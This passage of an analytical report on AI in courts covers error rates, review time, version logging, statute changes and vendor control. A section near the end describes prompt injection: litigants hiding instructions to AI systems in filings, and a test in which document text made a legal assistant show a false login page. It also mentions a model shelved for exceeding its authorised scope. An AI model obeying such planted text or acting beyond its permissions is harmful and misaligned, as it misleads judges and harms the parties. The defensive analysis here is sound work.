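The extra speed would not be worthwhile if more decisions were wrong. The appeal rate was slightly lower in districts with more trained judges. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, though this decrease was no longer statistically significant under the strictest corrections for multiple tests.

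Even a clear decrease would not prove that the decisions were correct. Whether a losing party appeals depends on cost, delay and the chance of winning. A tenant who cannot afford to appeal may accept a wrong eviction, and a well-written but wrong judgment may convince him that he never had a case.

The appeal rate also rises only slightly when errors increase. Suppose losing parties appeal 2% of correct decisions and 4% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, there will be 21 appeals (950 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.04). If the number of wrong decisions doubles to 100, there will be 22. A study could easily miss one extra appeal in 1,000 cases.

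The share of decisions that higher courts reverse would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues don't expect to be able to measure it for years. It would also cover only appealed cases.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model preferred the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for judges without JudgeGPT. Its preference matched the combined verdict of two Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%), so the score at least partly reflects what lawyers recognise as quality.

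A clear and well-reasoned opinion can still misstate what a witness said, and a reader who has only the opinion cannot tell. The judges supplied the opinions for their coursework and may have chosen their better ones. A GPT model might also favour text that another GPT model helped write. The text scores are reasonable evidence that JudgeGPT did not make the writing worse, but they cannot show that the right party won.

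For that, the court would need independent judges to decide a random sample of the same files again, without knowing which of the original judges had used JudgeGPT.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A judge who records her decision before opening the AI output cannot have been anchored by it. Judge Rodriguez in Texas sometimes works this way, and so did Sir Colin Birss, an English judge who had ChatGPT write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable answer.

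Judges who decide a case before consulting AI face a different risk. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. Because the model's arguments always supported their decisions, the judges could easily overlook errors in them.

The software could instead produce its own result without access to the judge's and alert her only if the two differ. Suppose the judge is wrong in 8% of yes-or-no cases, the software is wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 164 times. The judge is right in 92 of these disagreements and the software in 72. In another eight cases both are wrong, so the judge gets no alert.

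If the judge ignored every alert, she would be right in 56% of the disagreements (92 out of 164). The alerts therefore help only if she gets more than 56% of these cases right after reconsidering them. She and the system are likely to err on the same hard cases, so more than eight shared errors would go unnoticed. This design also saves no time on the decision itself, because the judge has to work through the whole case before she sees the system's output.

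### Showing sources beside claims

JudgeGPT's answers have footnotes that open the passages it retrieved. This makes it easier to spot a misdescribed case, but the judge still has to open the footnote and read the passage.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that software keep the full document on screen and highlight the important parts, rather than replace it with a summary. They also suggest showing several answers side by side and marking where they overlap, whereas an ordinary chat window shows only one answer.

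A judge in a hurry may read only the highlighted sentences and miss an exception in the next paragraph. She can still find the exception later, whereas a summary may have left it out.

Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to AI most in hard cases, where they are least sure of the answer. If so, a catch rate measured on routine cases would overstate how often judges catch errors in the cases where they use AI most.

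### Random second review

In a random second review, another judge decides a sample of cases again. She should work from the file without seeing the draft or the first decision, because otherwise the same text could mislead both judges.

Reviewing a sample of decisions corrects few errors directly. Suppose a court issues 10,000 decisions a year, 5.8% of them are wrong, and a second judge reviews 500. The sample will contain about 29 wrong decisions, and if she catches 60% of them, she finds about 17 of the year's 580. The main benefit is that the court learns roughly how often its decisions are wrong, though it has to exclude cases where the reviewer reaches a different result but both results are lawful.

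A court could measure the catch rate itself by adding drafts with known mistakes to the ones judges review, then removing the planted drafts before anything reaches the parties. If judges catch 60 out of 100 planted mistakes, the true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The test would also show how often judges introduce mistakes into correct drafts. Judges might object that their superiors could use the results against them, so the court should report figures only for the group as a whole.

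### The English duty to review every output

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) says that AI will support judicial decision-making but not replace it, with strict safeguards and robust testing. According to Legal Cheek, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work" and remains fully accountable. AI tools may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning or discretion.

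The statement also gives a central steering group sole responsibility for overseeing the development, testing and use of AI tools. Birss, the lead judge for AI, considers new products and pilots as a member of this group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) lists document summarisation and transcription among the current pilots. The statement accompanies the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which gives judges practical guidance on bias, hallucinations and confidentiality.

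Some courts restrict AI more tightly. According to the Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*, the Gujarat High Court in India has banned AI from weighing evidence, deciding bail or sentences, and drafting judgments. Judges there may still use it to find precedents and to improve the language of a draft, if the legal reasoning is their own. The ban avoids the problem of reviewing AI drafts, but the court gives up any benefit from them.

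The English duty has the advantage that a judge cannot blame the software for a mistake in her judgment, and a party knows who has to answer for it. The duty also covers outputs that look harmless, such as a transcript in which the software has dropped the word "not".

But making a judge responsible does not ensure she finds the errors. The judge in Dane County was fully responsible for every bail decision, and the PSA still changed some decisions without making them more accurate overall. The two American judges who withdrew orders in 2025 already had review procedures, but nobody applied them before the drafts went out. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to design their systems so that judges can stay alert to automation bias.

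### How long does verification take?

Verifying an AI summary can take as long as reading the file without one. At two minutes a page, a judge needs more than 13 hours to read a 400-page case file. If she reads it all to check the summary, the summary has saved her little time. If she checks only the pages that the summary cites, she will not find out what it omitted from the rest.

Judges can have very little time to check an AI's answers. In the Pakistani trial, the average judge spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing and decided 115 cases a month, which leaves about 37 minutes per case. For each question, JudgeGPT retrieves ten passages totalling about 7,500 words. Reading them all takes about half an hour, so a judge who fully checked one answer would have about seven minutes left for the rest of the research and writing on that case.

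English judges probably have more time than judges in Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues cite 30 judges per 100,000 people in England and Wales and fewer than two in Pakistan. But English courts also expect AI to save time. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice, predicted that AI would speed up judicial work and deliver justice sooner and at more proportionate cost.

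AI can save time under this duty only if checking its output takes less time than doing the work without AI. Suppose a judgment takes three hours to write and an AI draft takes two and a half hours to check properly, so the court saves half an hour. If the court schedules cases as though AI saved two hours, the judge has only one hour for the check. She can still approve the draft in that hour, and the record would not show what she skipped.

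The duty to review AI output is realistic when a judge can check the output much faster than she could produce it, as with a list of citations or an interest calculation. It is much less realistic for a summary of a long file or an assessment of conflicting testimony, where a proper check means doing the work again.

The steering group for the English pilots could test how review time affects the number of errors judges catch by planting errors in summaries and drafts and giving judges different amounts of time to review them. If, for example, judges caught 80% of the errors in two hours but only 40% in 30 minutes, the courts would know how much time to allow for each review before counting on any savings.

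## Control of a system in use: versions, records and hostile input

When a court measures how many of an AI system's errors its judges catch, the result applies only to the version tested. It may no longer hold if the vendor replaces the model, parliament amends a statute, or a party writes a filing to influence the software's output. A judge's review corrects one output at a time, so the court also needs ways to control the system across all its cases.

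### What the court must be able to do

| Power | Technical means |
|---|---|
| Limit the system's tasks and data | Accounts and permissions that open only certain files and functions |
| Reproduce an output | A stored copy of the input, the retrieved documents, the settings, the model version and the output |
| Compare versions | A fixed set of test cases that staff run on the old and the new version |
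| Suspend use | A switch for each function, which the court operates, and a manual procedure to replace the function |
| Find the cases an error affected | A searchable log that links every output to its case and version |

To prove what the judge saw, the court needs only the stored output. Running the system again also requires the old model, and even then two runs on the same input can produce different outputs. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the court usually cannot keep a copy. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, warn that today's results may disappear after next month's update. To show that nobody has altered a stored record, software can compute a hash of the record and store it separately. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the record changes.

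The record should include the steps the system took. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 analyse public comments on the repeal of a set of US environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it read about 1,200 pages and wrote a memo with citations. There were 88,800 comments, but its search log showed that it had taken only the top ten results of each search, which a judge could not have known from the memo alone.

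A court can suspend one function more easily if the rest of its software does not depend on it. According to Jia, Shanghai's alert programs exchange data with the case management system but run separately so that they do not disrupt it. A court with this design should be able to switch off a faulty alert and continue hearing cases.

### A wrong limitation period

A limitation period is the time a claimant has to sue. In an imaginary state, it is three years from the day the claimant learned of the damage. A court's AI tool calculates the deadline for suing and puts it in the case summary. On 1 March 2026, the vendor installs version 4.2, which mistakenly counts from the day the damage occurred.

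A homeowner's new pipe began to leak on 10 January 2023, and she discovered the damage on 2 May. She sued the plumber on 20 April 2026, twelve days before the deadline. But the summary gave the deadline as 10 January 2026, and the judge dismissed her claim as late. Her lawyer reported the mistake on 15 July.

The court's staff enter the same dates into version 4.1, which they have kept, and get the right answer. They switch off the calculation and tell judges to work out the dates by hand. Then they search the log:

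1. The tool summarised 6,000 cases between 1 March and 15 July.
2. In 900 of them, the summary contained a limitation date.
3. Staff recalculate all 900 dates, and 140 change.
4. In 22 of those cases, the claimant sued between the false deadline and the true one.
5. The judge noticed the mistake in five of the 22, the parties settled three, and 14 ended in a wrong dismissal.

Nobody can learn of damage before it occurs, so the false deadline is never later than the true one. Staff therefore do not have to look for claims that the error wrongly let through.

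The court can use the log to find the 14 judgments, but it then has to notify the parties, and a judge has to reconsider each case. If the deadline for an appeal has passed, the claimant may have no remedy unless the law allows the court to reopen a final judgment. The three settlements are even harder to correct, because a claimant who believed the false date may have accepted very little.

Each missing record makes the search harder:

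| Missing record | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Software version | Staff don't know when the update reached each courtroom, so they must search earlier months too |
| Task performed | Staff must open all 6,000 files instead of 900 |
| Dates entered | Staff must find the dates in each file by hand |
| Output shown to the judge | Nobody can tell whether the software or the judge made the mistake |

At 15 minutes a file, opening all 6,000 would take 1,500 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 would be faster, but the sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 14 wrong dismissals.

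If the lawyer had reported the mistake on 1 December, a court that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would no longer have had the logs from March, April and May. A safer rule is to keep the logs for as long as anyone can challenge the judgment.

### Testing again after every update

Running version 4.2 on old cases before installing it would probably have exposed the fault. Software engineers call this regression testing. They keep a fixed set of cases with known answers, run the old and new versions on it, and examine every case where their answers differ.

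Comparing only the overall scores of two versions can hide new errors. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one 960, the update may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20, all of which could concern limitation periods. The improvement is also uncertain, because if two equally good versions differed in correctness on 50 cases, the split would be at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

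The court should keep its test cases secret from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to them. It can also have the new version process current cases for a few weeks without showing anyone the output. Neither check can prevent harm if the vendor changes the model without notice.

The answer keys used to test models also go out of date. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (*NitiBench+*, 2026) rechecked their earlier set of Thai legal questions, which was based on the 2024 statutes. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations to the civil code no longer matched the law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. A system that correctly applied the new section could lose marks. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, and none grades whether a model used the right version of a statute.

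### When the law changes

Giving the system only the newest statutes would cause other errors, because courts often have to apply older law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed.

In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister's death, because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model's answer matched the court's when it was given the old text, but with the current text its answer was that the woman could claim. The section number is the same in both versions, so a citation check would show no error.

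The test of this effect covered 13 open-weight models and graded answers from 0 to 10, based on the Thai bar examination. Models that read the current text of an amended section lost 0.25 points on average. They lost 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed and nothing on the 331 where only the wording had. When the section had been repealed, the models found no text and lost 0.79 points. Even a small average loss matters because the version of the statute can determine who wins, as it did in the sister's case. The test uses the law in force on the day of the decision, but a court may have to apply the law from the day of the events, so some questions may still pair a case with the wrong text.

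*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models adapt when a statute changes. New statutes have no past judgments to compare against, so the researchers used pairs of cases whose relationship follows from the amendment. For example, if parliament raises the threshold for a crime from 3,000 to 5,000 euros, a theft of 4,000 should no longer count, while one of 6,000 still should. The researchers report that the models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. A model that ignores every amendment would show the same pattern. The language models adapted better only when the amendment changed the punishment.

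New precedents cause a similar problem even when the statute does not change. Cao, Wang and colleagues (*PILOT*, 2024) point out that early cases may rest on legal principles that courts no longer follow. Their system searches for relevant precedents and separately accounts for change over time. They report a significant improvement over methods designed for countries where precedent matters less.

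A system can also become less accurate because the mix of cases changes. If it is right in 95% of routine cases and 70% of cases of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 5% of the caseload, its overall accuracy is about 94%. If that share grows to 30%, accuracy drops to 87.5%, even though neither the software nor the law has changed. A court should therefore track the mix of cases as well as the system's accuracy.

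### Training on old judgments and testing on later ones

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how quickly a prediction program goes out of date. He divided about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions into three periods: before the annexation of Crimea in 2014, from then until the full-scale invasion of 2022, and since the invasion. He trained small language models on one period and tested them on all three. Each model had to predict from the facts in the judgment whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

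The table shows F1 scores for one model, XLM-R Large, averaged over the three outcomes. Guessing would score about 33.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The model trained on the oldest judgments lost 27.2 points on the newest ones, partly because the newest cases were harder for every model. Training on recent judgments raised the score only to 59.1, so about 18 points of the loss come from old training data and about nine from harder cases.

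Ovcharov argues that newer models do well on older cases because new statutes add to old ones more often than they abolish them. Another possible explanation is that the older cases are easier.

Retraining in date order largely solved the problem. A model trained on the three periods in turn gained 19 points on the newest cases and lost nothing on the oldest. Training in reverse order lowered the score on the newest cases by 12.2 points. Training a smaller model first on Swiss judgments improved its scores but did not reduce their decline over time.

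A similar court elsewhere should expect a smaller loss, because war changed Ukraine's courts and procedures far more than most countries' courts change in a decade. The models were also small and could process only about the first 512 tokens of each case. The study is still a good reason to test on the most recent judgments, since a random sample of all years would have hidden most of the loss.

### Filings that try to steer the model

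Court software often gives a language model the court's instructions and the parties' filings as a single text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the two, so a party can include text meant to steer the output, which is called prompt injection.

In August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who had repeatedly hidden instructions to AI systems in his filings. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the state's courts use no AI to review filings, so the text had no effect, but the judge held that the attempt was enough to justify sanctions. The man must now file on paper and in person. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the judge compared the hidden text to a secret message to the court, which the other side cannot see or answer.

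A labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará had fined two lawyers in May for the same conduct, according to OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026). That court did use AI, and Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that a system called Galileu flagged the text before the model processed it. The same article says that vLex's Vincent, a commercial legal assistant, had no such protection when security researchers tested it in December 2025. Text in a document made Vincent display a false login page. The vendor has since fixed the flaw.

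In the state of Minas Gerais, CIJMG's technical note for judges, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), treats hidden instructions as a new form of bad-faith litigation.

None of these reports gives the share of hostile texts that Galileu misses. To measure it, the court would have to plant harmless examples and count how many the filter catches, because a hostile filing that gets past the filter in ordinary use looks like any other.

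Courts can combine several defences:

- Software can compare the text a person sees on the page with the text the model receives. This exposes hidden text but not a visible sentence addressed to the model.
- A filter can search for instructions. It will also flag a legitimate filing that quotes one.
- The court can tell the model to treat filings only as material to analyse. The model may not obey.
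- Staff can remove a suspicious passage, run the system again and compare the outputs. This helps only after somebody has noticed the passage.

Even a good filter produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 filings are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches nine hostile filings and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Staff who check 1,000 harmless filings may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

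Even without a filter, a model may ignore the hidden text. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the American outlet 404 Media gave the Connecticut filing to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the man and, in reply to a follow-up question, wrote that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. This was one informal trial, and ChatGPT's account of what it did may not be accurate.

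A filing can mislead a model without containing any instruction. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on passages of EU law with altered dates, exceptions or relationships between two acts. The models were free to disregard misleading passages but tended to rely on them, and larger models did so more. Language models wrote the questions and the altered passages, and the test did not include the newest commercial models. The result still supports taking the text of the law from the court's own database and never from a party's filing.

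Chen and colleagues test LexGuard both with changes to a case that should alter which statute applies and with changes that should not, including planted instructions. A court needs both kinds of test, as it does when checking consistency.

### Instructions and permissions

An instruction such as "Do not open sealed files" is part of the text the model receives. The model will usually follow it, but a filing or an unusual case can lead it to do something else. A permission works outside the model. If the model's account has no access to sealed files, the file server refuses the request, whatever the model outputs.

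In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

A summarising tool needs to read the files of one case and return text to one judge. It doesn't need access to the internet or other cases, or the power to publish. If a hostile filing steers a tool with only these permissions, the worst result is a bad summary. The case management system could also refuse to publish any order until a second person has approved it. That would have stopped the two faulty American drafts of 2025, unless the second person had approved them without checking.

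Permissions cannot make the summary accurate. A tool permitted to summarise both sides' arguments might still leave out the defendant's best one, and the file server that enforces those permissions will not detect the omission.

### Vendor-hosted and court-run systems

Ho and Martin compare the ways American courts could obtain AI. They favour a testing environment, or sandbox, that the judiciary would run itself. Judges could give the same question to models from several firms and compare the answers with known outcomes. At first they could use only public records.

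| | Vendor's legal product | Model on the court's own computers | Proposed sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on updates | Vendor | Court | Model vendors, who must give notice |
| Who can keep full records | Mainly the vendor | Court | Court |
| Choice of models | Vendor's | Models the court can download or build | Leading models from several firms |

A court has the most control over a model when it runs the model on its own computers, but this is expensive. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model for sentencing at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts, which are short of technical staff, could do the same. Stanford University runs a sandbox for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on the models. A court that later added confidential files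 to such a sandbox would presumably need stricter security and more staff.

The proposed contracts would forbid vendors from keeping the court's data or training on it, and would require them to give notice of important model changes. The court would then need to keep its own log, because a vendor that has deleted the data cannot help find the judgments affected by a wrong limitation period. Notice would not let the court block a change. A court told of an update two weeks ahead can test it, but if the old model is then withdrawn, the court must accept the new one or stop using the service. It could ask for a guaranteed period in which both versions remain available.

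Vendors might also give courts a different product from the one other customers get. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified officials who regulated it and showed them a false version of its app. Ho and Martin want contracts to limit how differently vendors can treat courts. A court could check whether it is getting the same product by also running its test cases through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the results, allowing for random variation.

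In *Designing AI for Courts* (2023), Komoda, an assistant judge from Japan, argues that relying too much on commercial products makes courts less accountable and less responsive. He wants judges and clerks who handle cases to help design the systems. Shanghai has partly done this. Jia writes that judges there can build screening programs themselves on a platform that requires little coding, and that some expensive earlier systems, built to order by technology companies, had very few users. Jia heads the court that runs the programme, so an independent study would be more convincing.

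### Who sets the defaults?

A default is the setting that applies unless somebody changes it, such as the cut-off for "high risk" or the order in which a summary presents the facts. Most judges will keep most defaults, so whoever sets them influences thousands of cases.

If a vendor sets them, its commercial interests may influence its choices, and it may itself be a party to a case. Ho and Martin warn that an AI firm should not be able to adjust its strategy in a lawsuit by reading the judge's earlier questions to its model.

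Judges may still lack control if a government system replaces the vendor's. The state is a party to every criminal, tax and asylum case. A ministry that runs the software could change the summaries of asylum appeals so that they begin with contradictions in the applicant's account. More appeals might then fail, and applicants would not know why, even if every sentence in the summaries were true and every judge could still read the whole file and decide freely.

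A system run by the court's leadership avoids the conflict with the ministry but can still constrain individual judges. In Shanghai, for example, whoever sets the alert threshold also influences which decisions a judge has to defend.

Courts can treat a change to the default settings like a new version of the model. Staff would first run the old and new settings on the same past cases, a committee of judges would have to approve the change, and the log would record who asked for it. For the asylum summaries, judges could decide a sample of old appeals without knowing which setting produced the summaries they read, and the court could publish how many results changed.
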